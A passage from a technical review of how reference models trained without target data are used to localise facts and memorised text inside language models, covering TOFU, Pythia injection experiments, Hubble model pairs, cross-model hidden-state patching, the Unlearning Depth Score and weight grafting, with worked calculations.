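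*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) generalised the score from one example to a set of examples, and from average outputs to distributions of outputs. The second change matters when the target data clearly affects the outputs but leaves their average the same, for example if every run with the data gives an answer a probability of 50%, while half the runs without it give 10% and the other half 90%. Ye and colleagues calculated such differences with a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, which took 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of 100 hours for 4,500 trained networks. The approximation predicts outputs, so it too provides no trained layers to compare.

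Retraining only the last layer is another shortcut that fails. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained its last layer on random subsets while keeping the other layers fixed. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from the images that were supposed to be missing, so every layer of a reference model must be trained without the target data. The result also suggests that most of the memorisation in this network took place before the last layer.

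Even a properly trained reference model is usually only one of the many models covered by the second average in the definition. Organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition asked for more than 500 copies of each model, which would take too much compute for large language models. Fine-tuning small models takes little enough compute to make a smaller set practical. To test their unlearning measure, Lee and colleagues used 30 models trained with the target data and 30 trained without it. Most localisation studies compare only one model of each kind, so some of any difference they find is due to chance.

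### Five ways to obtain a reference model

| Reference model | What is equal | What still differs | Cost | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch without the target data | Architecture, settings, all other data | Chance, and the make-up or number of training batches | Another complete training run | Any knowledge, if the target data includes all its sources |
| Base model fine-tuned on the retained data only | Pretraining, answer format, retained facts | Chance, and slightly less fine-tuning | Another fine-tuning run | Facts taught only in fine-tuning |
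| Checkpoint trained further without injected text | All earlier training, order of the other data | The ordinary text that the injections replaced | Two short continuations of pretraining | New text seen late in pretraining |
| Base model before fine-tuning | Pretraining | Everything that fine-tuning changed | None | The effect of fine-tuning as a whole |
| Released pair of pretrained models | Architecture, nearly all data and its order | Chance, replaced text, all the other inserted texts | A download | Texts that the developers inserted |

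Retraining from scratch comes closest to the definition of a reference model, and it is the only one of these methods that works for knowledge an existing model learned at an unknown point in pretraining. Deleting documents, however, either shortens training or moves other documents into different batches. Replacing the deleted documents with new text avoids this, but the reference model is then trained on text that the full model was not. Retraining a commercial language model is usually too expensive, and Lee and colleagues note that a reference model is often unavailable in production.

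Two networks that start from different random weights can represent the same information in different neurons. The three methods that start from a shared base model or checkpoint largely avoid this problem, so they suit experiments that move hidden states or weights from one model to the other.

### Fine-tuning without some of the facts

If a model learned the facts in fine-tuning, a researcher only needs to repeat that stage to train a reference model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark designed for this situation. GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 about each of 200 invented authors. When the prompt was generic, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "shadows" in the title, details a model might have guessed from its pretraining. The final prompts specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations,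 and supplied title words taken from real books.

The benchmark has three divisions, which leave out 2, 10 or 20 authors. The corresponding reference models, often called retain99, retain95 and retain90, start from the same base model as the full model and are trained only on the remaining authors. Every model is trained for five passes through its data in batches of 32 pairs. The full model therefore gets 625 updates and retain90 about 563, so the two differ slightly in amount of training as well as in the facts they were trained on.

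The divisions are nested as Lee and colleagues use them. Retain90 was trained without 20 of the authors, retain95 without 10 of those 20, and retain99 without 2 of those 10. Researchers can therefore check whether a method indicates more missing knowledge for a model that lacks more of it.

Fine-tuning raised the average overlap between a Llama-2-7B model's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was well above zero before fine-tuning, even though the model had no information about the authors, presumably because a sensible answer repeats words from the question.

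Maini and colleagues prefer to compare models by the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. They avoid plain probabilities because these can differ between two reference models trained from different random seeds. The distribution of the truth ratio over the 20 target authors differed clearly between the full model and retain90 (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹). On the authors that both had seen, they could not distinguish Llama-2-7B from Phi-1.5, a much smaller model trained on the same data (p = 0.90).

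### Continuing pretraining with and without a text

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) built pairs of models for text seen in pretraining. They started from checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and data order are public.

1. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the Pythia data ended, and checked that no passage shared 50 or more characters with that data.
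2. They trained the control model, which serves as the reference, for some further steps on the original data in its original order.
3. They trained the treatment model from the same checkpoint on the same data, but at regular intervals they replaced a piece of it with one of the new passages.

Both models also need the same optimiser state. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients. If researchers reset these averages, the first few batches have too much influence. For most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore went back to an earlier checkpoint, trained from there on a million examples with a new optimiser, and used the resulting optimiser state.

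In one setting, a small model was trained on a passage once every 50,000 examples and tested after 40 appearances. That takes 2 million examples, or about 2,000 steps at Pythia's usual batch size, whereas the latest checkpoint had already been trained for 80,000 steps. The injected passages made up less than 0.04% of the data.

Huang and colleagues call the control model an approximate counterfactual. Unlike the treatment model, it was trained on the ordinary text that the injections replaced. The method also covers only text introduced at the chosen checkpoint, and where a model stores a passage might depend on when in training the passage appears. But the two models share everything learned before that checkpoint, so the method is well suited to patching between them.

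Their study also shows why a reference model matters for verbatim text. They looked at rare sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce, apparently after very few exposures. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and another 17% continued a pattern such as a series of numbers. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the sequence could already produce it. This checkpoint served as a rough reference model and showed that the model did not need the exposure to produce the sequence.

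### Ready-made pairs: Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of language models whose training data differ by a known set of texts from the start of pretraining. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model from the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. The four main pairs have 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens.

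Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. They then placed each text between two documents in a training sequence and cut the sequence back to its original length, so the rest of the data kept almost the same order. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The whole project took 200,000 GPU hours, but researchers who download the models don't have to repeat that work.

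They assigned the number of copies at random, from 0 to 256. With ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model recites a sentence because it saw it often or because the sentence is easy to predict. Random assignment separates these two explanations. The texts with zero copies also serve as a control, since neither model saw them. If the two models differ as much on an unseen biography as on an inserted one, the difference does not come from the facts in the inserted biography.

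The two models in a pair differ by hundreds of thousands of insertions, so we cannot attribute a change in a layer's weights to one biography. Measurements on a particular text are more specific, if the other insertions do not affect them. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright material, one with only the privacy material and one with only the test questions. On the material it was trained with, each model performed like the main perturbed model. This rules out large effects between the three groups, but not between two biographies.

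Wei and colleagues suggest using the inserted texts to study whether knowledge lies in particular parameters. Their invented biographies include nationalities, birthplaces and long random identifiers. The identifiers are especially useful because a reference model has almost no chance of guessing one. Researchers can also use the models to test whether results from fine-tuning hold for pretraining, which they cannot do with TOFU.

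### Separating facts from format

The easiest reference model to obtain is the base model, but fine-tuning teaches more than the target facts. A base model asked about an invented author may continue with another question or write a long paragraph. After fine-tuning, it gives one short answer in the expected style. Layers that learned this answer format differ between the two models even if they hold none of the facts.

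A third model can separate the two effects. Suppose that the base model gives the correct name a probability of 1%, a model trained only on the format gives it 6%, and the full model gives it 90%. In natural logarithms, the total gain is

ln(90/1) = ln(6/1) + ln(90/6), or 4.5 = 1.8 + 2.7

About 40% of the gain comes from learning what kind of answer to give. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole gain would appear to come from the facts. The remaining 2.7 also includes any benefit that arises only when the model has both the format and the facts, so the separation is not perfect.

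TOFU's reference models already provide this control because they learn the same format from data about other authors. This is why the reference model in the earlier example could output the right kind of sentence but with a wrong name, "Hiroshi Saito".

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) made a stricter reference model for experiments that move weights between models. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented films starring pairs of real actors. Their method relies on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" often cannot complete "B starred with". They trained the task model on each pair in only one order, and the relation model on both. For the film *Difficult Pair*, for example, every sentence in the task model's training data named Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett. When they asked both models for Hartnett's co-star,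 the task model had learned the format, the film and both names, but not how to get from Hartnett to Cruise.

This isolates knowledge of a relation in one direction, which is narrower than knowing that the two actors appeared together. The relation model may also have learned from the reversed sentences the more general fact that actors like Cruise, who always came first in the task model's data, can be the answer to such a question. A task model trained on both orders for other pairs of actors would control for that, but it would not have learned anything about the tested pair.

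Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge, and a comparison with the base model includes that damage. Nief and colleagues noticed such forgetting in their small models, so they repeated some experiments with gentler training and ordinary web text mixed in. They also fine-tuned a Gemma model on Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. They caution that the model's earlier training data may have included information about some of these films. If so, the comparison would miss the knowledge that the base model already had.

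## What does moving hidden states between the two models show?

In cross-model patching, researchers run the full model and the reference model on the same text, then replace a hidden state in one with the state from the same layer and token in the other. Patching within one model swaps states between different prompts, but here the prompt is the same and the weights differ. Apart from chance, the states therefore differ because the two models learned different things.

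*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to find out why training Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at keeping track of objects. The model read seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The original model was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. All three models rely mainly on a chain of attention heads to do this. Some heads find the position of the correct object, others pass that position to the last token, and the last heads in the chain use it to look up the object and copy it.

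Prakash and colleagues put the outputs of a fine-tuned model's heads into the original model, one group of heads at a time. The outputs of the copying heads alone raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. The outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy by a large amount.

The copying heads' outputs came from a complete run of the fine-tuned model, so they include the effects of any improvement earlier in the chain. The result therefore does not show that fine-tuning changed only these heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement came partly from the heads both models use and partly from additional ones.

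Cross-model patching also helps when researchers cannot find a suitable second prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models that have learned two contradictory biographies of the same person. Patching within such a model would require a prompt about someone else who shares the relevant attribute, but the model might not recall that person reliably, or might confuse the two people. The researchers instead took hidden states from a clean model, trained from the same base model on only one biography per person.

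### The two directions

If putting the reference model's hidden state into the full model makes the answer less likely, the full model's own state contained something that it needed and that the reference model's state lacks. The reverse test puts the full model's state into the reference model. If the reference model then gives the answer, that state is enough to produce it when combined with layers that never learned the fact.

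The six-layer transformer from the first section shows what each test would find. Learning France's capital changed only the MLP block of layer 2, which now adds a coded pattern at the token "France". Layer 3 translates the pattern into "Paris", and layer 4 copies "Paris" to the final token. Suppose the reference model is identical except that its layer 2 never learned to add the pattern.

| Tokens whose states the researcher replaces | Reference model's states remove the answer from the full model | Full model's states produce the answer in the reference model |
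|---|---|---|
| Final token only | after layers 4 to 6 | after layers 4 to 6 |
| All tokens | after layers 2 to 6 | after layers 2 to 6 |

If the researcher replaces only the final token's state after layer 3, the full model loses nothing, because its layer 4 can still fetch "Paris" from the token "France". Replacing the states of all tokens removes this route, because it is equivalent to joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. The result therefore changes at layer 2, where the learning took place. The two studies of invented authors described below replaced states only at the tokens from which the model predicts the answer. They can therefore show the layer by which a fact has reached those tokens, but the fact may have been present at other tokens several layers earlier.

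The two directions agree in this example because learning changed only one layer. Suppose layer 3 also had to learn its translation, and the researcher replaces the states of all tokens. Moving the reference model's states after layer 2 into the full model still removes the answer, because those states lack the coded pattern. But moving the full model's states after layer 2 into the reference model no longer produces the answer, because the reference model's layer 3 cannot translate them. The reference model produces the answer only when it receives the full model's states from after layer 3.

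The order reverses if two layers can each supply the answer on their own. If those are layers 2 and 5, the full model's states produce the answer in the reference model from layer 2 onwards, while the full model loses the answer only once the researcher replaces its states after layer 5. A gap between the two directions can therefore indicate whether the changed layers depend on one another or can each supply the answer alone. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran both directions on the same pairs of models and found that some behaviours need many more trained layers to install than to remove, as expected if the changed layers depend on one another.

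### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues developed the Unlearning Depth Score to test whether unlearning has removed a fact from a model's hidden states or only changed its answers. It uses the full model, the reference model and the unlearned model. In the main experiments, all three were versions of a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the target data were TOFU's 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors.

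The researchers had GPT-5.2 split each answer into an opening and a key phrase that states the fact. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the name is the key phrase. They then gave the full model the question and the whole correct answer, and recorded the probability of each token in the key phrase given the correct tokens before it, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. Because the model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous one, they patched the hidden state just before each token of the key phrase.

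In stage one, they replace the full model's states at these tokens with the reference model's, one layer at a time, and measure

drop₁ = average over the key phrase of (ln p before patching − ln p after patching)

where p is the probability of the correct token. If patching cuts the probability of every token from 80% to 40%, the drop is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A layer counts as knowledge-encoding for a fact if drop₁ exceeds 0.05, meaning that patching cuts the probability of a typical token by about 5% of its original value. The threshold is meant to exclude noise, but two models can also differ by this much for reasons unrelated to the fact. On average, 10.9 of the 16 layers passed. This high number is not surprising, because a fact that reaches the final token in layer 6, for example, usually stays in the residual stream, so replacing that token's state after any later layer will remove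 it.

In stage two, the researchers repeat the procedure with states from the unlearned model, which gives drop₂. If those states still contain the fact, the full model can use them and the drop is close to zero. If unlearning has removed as much as the reference model lacks, drop₂ is about equal to drop₁. For each knowledge-encoding layer, they calculate

layer ratio = drop₂ / drop₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

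and combine the ratios into a weighted average:

score = sum of (drop₁ × layer ratio) / sum of drop₁

Both sums run over the knowledge-encoding layers. Because drop₁ is positive at all of these layers, multiplying it by the ratio gives back drop₂, limited to the range from 0 to drop₁. The score is therefore

score = sum of (drop₂, limited to the range from 0 to drop₁) / sum of drop₁

The score is the share of the reference model's total effect that the unlearned model reproduces. A score of 0 means the fact is intact in the unlearned model's states, and 1 means at least as much is missing from them as from the reference model's. A model's overall score is the average over the 394 of 400 facts that have at least one knowledge-encoding layer.

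### A worked example

Lee and colleagues give detailed figures for one answer, whose key phrase is "historical fiction". The unlearned model had been trained to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. The researchers number the layers from 0 to 15 and give figures for every second layer, starting at layer 5. Layer 5 did not pass the threshold.

| Layer | drop₁ | drop₂ | Layer ratio | drop₂ after limiting | Share of the weight |
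|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1% |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 8% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 20% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.299 | 31% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 40% |
| Sum | 4.249 | | | 0.862 | 100% |

These five layers give a score of 0.862 / 4.249, or about 0.20. Lee and colleagues report 0.209 for all knowledge-encoding layers, including the even-numbered ones, whose values they do not print. By this measure, the unlearned model's states still contained about four-fifths of what the target data had added.

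At layer 7, the unlearned model's state made the phrase slightly more likely, so drop₂ was negative and the limit raised it to zero. At layer 15, the reference model's state cut the probability of a typical token to 18% of its original value (e^−1.713), while the unlearned model's state cut it only to 65%.

The last two printed layers account for 71% of the weight, so the score depends mostly on states near the output. It could change little even if unlearning had completely removed the fact from layers 7 and 9. Layers near the output tend to have the largest drops because their states contain the contributions of all earlier layers, and because the full model has few layers left in which to retrieve the phrase again from the unpatched tokens.

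The layers where drop₁ grows are more useful for locating the fact than the layer where it is largest. In this example, drop₁ grows by 0.29 between layers 7 and 9, then by 0.49, 0.46 and 0.41 over the next three steps. No single layer stands out, which suggests that the phrase builds up gradually at these tokens over the second half of the network.

Lee and colleagues also patched components inside each layer. Patching the state after the whole layer gave the largest drop at every depth, and the gap grew towards the output. This would be expected if many layers contribute, because a component's output contains only what that component adds, while the state contains the sum of everything added so far. A large drop at layer 11 therefore does not show that layer 11 added the fact.

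### What the reference model adds to the score

Lee and colleagues tested the score on models for which they knew how much knowledge should be missing. In stage two, they replaced the unlearned model with TOFU's reference models, which were trained without data on 2, 10 or all 20 of the target authors. They did this for Llama models of three sizes.

| Share of target data the model had not seen | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
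|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the full model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% (the stage-one reference model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows follow from the score's definition. Patching the full model's states into itself should change nothing, and the bottom row uses the same model in both stages, so drop₂ equals drop₁. Only the two middle rows test the score, and there it closely follows the share of missing data. Lee and colleagues attribute the largest model's lower scores to its greater capacity, arguing that a small difference in training data changes its hidden states less. In a separate comparison, the score was better than 19 other measures at distinguishing models trained with the target data from models trained without it.

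For companies that have no reference model, Lee and colleagues tried running stage two alone and averaging drop₂ over all layers and facts. They ranked 150 unlearned models this way and compared the ranking with the one from the full score. The rank correlation was 0.994, where 1 means identical rankings, and 96.7% of the models moved by no more than 10 places.

The order hardly changes because the sum of drop₁ for a given fact is the same for every unlearned model, so dividing by it cannot change which model scores higher on that fact. The rankings can differ only because the full score limits drop₂, leaves out some layers, and weights some facts more than others. The stage-one baseline therefore mainly sets the scale.

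That scale matters for judging whether a fact is gone. Suppose two facts each have only one knowledge-encoding layer, and drop₂ is 0.3 for both. If the first fact is easy to guess, the reference model's state may also cause a drop of 0.3, which gives a score of 1. If the second is a rare name with a drop₁ of 3.0, its score is 0.1. Without the reference model, the two results look the same. Stage one also determines which layers count as encoding the fact, so stage two alone can compare unlearning methods but cannot show which layers the target data changed.

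Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't measure excessive damage. A method that fills the hidden states with noise can cause a drop₂ far larger than drop₁ and still receive a perfect score. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the model's general abilities.

A change in the score can also reflect a change in how the model begins its answer. One model had been trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target authors. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, but between 0.025 and 0.049 on questions about names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates "Yes", and so changes deeper layers, but does not negate a person's name.

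The procedure could also explain the result. In a yes-or-no answer the key phrase comes first, so the patched state is the one where the unlearned model would begin to say "I don't know". For a name, the researchers have already supplied "The author's full name is", after which "I don't know" no longer fits. The high score on yes-or-no questions may therefore show that the model is now set to give a different reply, even if it still stores the fact. Rewording the yes-or-no answers so that "Yes" comes later in the sentence would test this.

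### Grafting the full model's state into the reference model

Kim and colleagues moved states in the opposite direction, between the two Llama models that answered "Takashi Nakamura" and "Hiroshi Saito" in the first section. For each token in the correct answers about the target authors, they ran both models on the question and the preceding part of the answer. They then used a method they call grafting, which replaces a single vector in the reference model, the last token's state after a chosen layer, with the full model's state and then runs the reference model's remaining layers.

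Grafted states raised the reference model's accuracy on these tokens from 61% to 100%. Its layers had never learned about these authors, so the information that corrected its predictions must have come from the grafted states. Causal tracing cannot show this, as the Space Needle example made clear.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model produces an answer in two stages, formation and readout. During formation, the earlier layers encode the next token in the hidden state. During readout, the remaining layers turn that state into a prediction, and even a model that never learned the fact can perform this second stage.

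The rise to 100% is weak evidence for this by itself, because a graft after the last layer is almost certain to work. After that layer, the model only rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output table. These two steps should be almost identical in both models, since they started from the same base model and had nearly the same fine-tuning. The reference model will then predict whatever the full model was about to predict, even if that token did not become the full model's top prediction until the last layer.

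How early the grafts begin to work determines how much the experiment shows about readout. If they succeed from layer 18 of 32 onwards, 14 layers that never learned the fact can turn the state into the right answer. If they succeed only from layer 31, just one such layer has done so, which is little evidence.

Kim and colleagues therefore recorded a boundary for each token, the earliest layer from which every graft succeeds:

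boundary = smallest layer l such that grafts after layers l, l + 1, … and the last layer all make the correct token the most likely one

For example, if grafts work after layer 14, fail after layers 15 and 16, and work after every layer from 17 onwards, the boundary is 17. Kim and colleagues treat the isolated success at layer 14 as probable noise. They measured the boundary only for the 39% of tokens that the reference model had failed to predict, and found that it varied widely between tokens. An average over many facts would hide these differences, as with causal tracing. Kim and colleagues' unlearning method uses an estimate of this boundary to choose a layer for each input.

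Some of the variation may come from how close the reference model already was to the right answer. If it gives the correct name a probability of 25% and a wrong name 30%, the graft has to shift the difference between their logits by only ln(30/25), or 0.18. If the correct name starts at 0.1% and the wrong name is still at 30%, the required shift is ln(300), or 5.7. A state that contains only weak information about the name would be enough in the first case but not in the second, so the boundary would come earlier in the first case even if both facts entered the network at the same layer. Recording the change in log-probability at each layer, as Lee and colleagues do, would help separate these cases.

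The boundary also depends on which token receives the graft. Because Kim and colleagues replaced only the last token's state, an early graft can fail even if the full model has already retrieved the fact at the author's name or another earlier token. The boundary is therefore best read as the depth by which the last token's state contains enough information for the answer, though the model may have retrieved the fact earlier.

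The part of the state responsible for the improvement may also be quite small. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning had improved a model's accuracy on a task. At layer 18, the researchers transferred into the base model only the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lay along 16 directions in which the two models differed. The base model then reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Transferring a different set of coordinates, which described a circular pattern in the states, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

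### Can a reference model recite a passage it never saw?

Reproducing a passage verbatim requires predicting many tokens correctly, whereas a name takes only a few. Huang and colleagues tested whether hidden states can transfer such a passage from a treatment model to its control model, using 12-layer Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The treatment model had seen the injected passages once every 10,000 training examples. The researchers examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the treatment model had memorised. They excluded about a quarter of these tokens because the control model could already predict them, presumably from its general knowledge of language.

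The researchers ran both models on the opening of a passage and put the treatment model's states into the control model. When they did this after the last layer, the control model produced the correct next token 85% of the time. Only the output step remained, so the 15% of failures must come from differences between the two models' output steps, even though the models share a checkpoint and nearly all their later training data.

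The success rate fell to almost zero when the next four tokens all had to be correct. Accumulated errors cannot explain this, because four independent predictions with a success rate of 85% would all be right 52% of the time. Patches after the last layer failed because no attention heads follow, so the patched states cannot influence any token after the next one. But patches in earlier layers failed too, although later heads could still read the patched states while the control model was producing the rest of the passage. Evidently, the hidden states of the opening at any one layer do not contain the whole continuation.

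Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Within the treatment model, they replaced states in the opening with states from random text. The model still produced some memorised tokens correctly because those tokens depended on closer words, as a closing bracket depends on the opening bracket before it. The model seems to reconstruct a passage token by token, combining memorised details with ordinary prediction.

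Huang and colleagues then asked how much of this work the control model's own weights could do. For the MLP block in a given layer, they compared three interventions:

- **Neither:** the rest of the layer's result comes from the treatment model, but the control model's MLP block works on its own input.
- **Input:** the control model's MLP block also receives the treatment model's input, which it processes with its own weights.
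- **Output:** the MLP block's output comes from the treatment model as well.

They measured how often each intervention produced the next memorised token and calculated

reuse = (success with input − success with neither) / (success with output − success with neither)

For example, if the success rates are 20% with neither, 50% with the input and 70% with the output, the reuse is (50 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 60%. The control model's block produces 60% of the improvement that the treatment model's block does, although the control model was never trained on the passage. The same calculation works for attention blocks.

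In most layers, reuse was above 50% for both kinds of block. It was only about 30% for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, counting from 0. Huang and colleagues think these early blocks probably store memorised information. They conclude that recitation relies heavily on abilities the model learned from other text, and that this makes the memorised part hard to isolate. The quarter of tokens they left out supports this conclusion, since the control model could predict those without any help.

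The reuse figures are less conclusive about the network as a whole. Each one describes a single block that received its input from the treatment model, whose earlier layers had already done their part of the recall. Even if every block reproduced 60% of its counterpart's effect, the control model might still fail completely when all its blocks ran together, as it does without patches. A reuse of 50% also leaves half of the block's contribution unexplained. The calculation covers only the next token in a small model, so it may not describe how larger models recite long passages.

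Still, unlike replacing a whole hidden state, the reuse test separates the effect of a block's input from the effect of its weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes cross-model patching as a way to find where information starts to affect the output during a run. That point may be several layers after the weights that store the learned fact. Nief and colleagues point out that patching also overwrites whatever else the state contained, which makes it hard to trace an effect to one component. They therefore exchange weights between the models and let the resulting model compute its own hidden states.

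## What does moving weights between the two models show?

Weight grafting copies some of one model's weights into the other and runs the mixed model on a prompt. (Kim and colleagues also call their method grafting, but it moves hidden states.) The difference between weight grafting and patching is visible in a single layer. In the reference model, the layer receives a hidden state h, has weights W, and adds F(h, W) to h. In the full model, the same layer receives h′, has weights W′, and adds F(h′, W′) to h′.

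| Intervention on the reference model | State after the layer |
|---|---|
| None | h + F(h, W) |
| Patch the whole state | h′ + F(h′, W′) |
| Patch only what the layer adds | h + F(h′, W′) |
| Graft the layer's weights | h + F(h, W′) |

With either kind of patch, h′ includes what the full model's earlier layers computed, so a restored fact may come from those layers rather than this one. A graft keeps the reference model's input to the layer, so any change must come from the grafted weights. If learning did not change those weights, grafting them has no effect, however much information passes through the layer.

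In the six-layer transformer where learning France's capital changed only layer 2, patching the states of all tokens after any layer from 2 to 6 makes the reference model answer "Paris". Of the six possible single-layer grafts, only the one at layer 2 produces that answer.

### One mask for the whole text

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that would transfer a skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then combined each fine-tuned model with the base model:

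grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × original weight

The mask m is 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. To find it, the researchers started with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, then took 100 gradient steps that added or dropped weights to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task.

The resulting masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. On film reviews, the grafted model was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the fine-tuned model. In judging whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model was right 84.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. Panigrahi and colleagues report that the grafts recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. This measure is generous, because guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no task. On the question task, the fine-tuned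 model beat guessing by 38 points and the grafted model beat it by 34.7, or 91% as much.

Choosing the weights that had changed most, instead of searching for them, worked much worse, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The search may also account for some of the success, because using labelled examples to decide which of millions of changes to keep is itself a form of training. Running the same search on random changes of the same size would show how much it contributes. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) replaced the small number of gradient steps with an explicit penalty on the size of the mask and got similar accuracy on language tasks, so at least that detail of the search matters little.

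Whether a small mask exists also depends on the optimiser. The results above are for models trained with plain gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser, no small mask worked well unless they also penalised the total change in the weights. The two optimisers gave similar accuracy in their setup, so two models can be equally good at a task even if only one of them has the skill in a few thousand weights.

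### Two routes to a co-star

A static mask applies to every token, so it cannot show whether a model retrieves a fact when it processes a name or only when it is about to answer. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, chooses the weights separately for each token. The mixed model processes a prompt one token at a time, and any part of it can switch between the fine-tuned and original weights from one token to the next. Attention heads at later tokens can still read what they stored for earlier tokens, so information from a name processed with fine-tuned weights can reach a token processed with the original weights.

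They made three datasets, each with 1,000 invented relations. One placed real actors in invented films, another placed invented actors in invented films, and the third shuffled real actors among real films. Five article templates and five question templates gave just under 10,000 training texts per dataset. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 XL with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters.

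A test prompt might be "Tom Cruise stars in a movie with". The researchers counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The table shows the results for real actors in invented films when the researchers used all the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and none at the others.

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
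|---|---|
| First actor and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in all four models |
| Everything except these | Near zero in all four |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in Pythia and GPT-2 XL |
| First actor only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero in three models, much higher in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the first actor | Higher than the last token alone in every model but Gemma |

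Nief and colleagues infer two routes. In the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name. In the recall route, the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token, even if the model has processed the actor's name with its original weights. At least one route is necessary, since using the fine-tuned weights at all the other tokens has almost no effect.

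The best evidence that the recall route can work alone comes from Gemma, and the best evidence for the enrichment route comes from GPT-2 XL. Gemma's fine-tuned version scored 100%, and the recall route alone reached 53%, but using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token gave accuracy near zero. Fine-tuned weights at the actor's name therefore help Gemma mainly when the last token has them too. GPT-2 XL is the exception, because it can use an enriched name even with its original weights at the last token, while its recall route is weak. Nief and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL's enrichment is stronger because it has 48 layers, compared with 16 to 32 in the others, but the four models also differ in architecture and training data.

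The tokens between the first actor's name and the end of the prompt may contribute too. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using fine-tuned weights everywhere except at that name did far better than using them at the last token alone. Nief and colleagues suspect that the tokens in between also extract the co-star and that the last token then reads it from them.

Counting any correct name in the top five tokens as a success also makes the recall route look stronger than it would in ordinary use. Nief and colleagues print the most likely tokens for five randomly chosen examples in which only Gemma's last token had fine-tuned weights. The correct name was among the top five in four examples but came first in only one. In one of the four, the correct name, "Uta", had a probability of 0.8%, compared with 90.1% for "John". They chose this measure because a model may be about to name the film instead, or may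 split the actor's name into tokens differently. Those concerns are reasonable, but a model that would answer "John" has not recalled the fact in the usual sense.

The pattern held in several variations. The last token of the prompt above is also the preposition that belongs to "stars", so the researchers tried a question ending with "An actor named" and got similar results. Results were also similar across the three datasets. With gentler fine-tuning, and with a Gemma model fine-tuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two positions together remained effective, but each route alone was weaker. How well one route works alone may therefore depend on how intensively the model was trained on the fact.

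Patching within single models also suggests that a model can retrieve a fact by several routes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that within both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, different sets of layers could each compute the same fact about the same entity. A successful graft therefore identifies one sufficient place, and there may be others.

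### Separating the task from the relation

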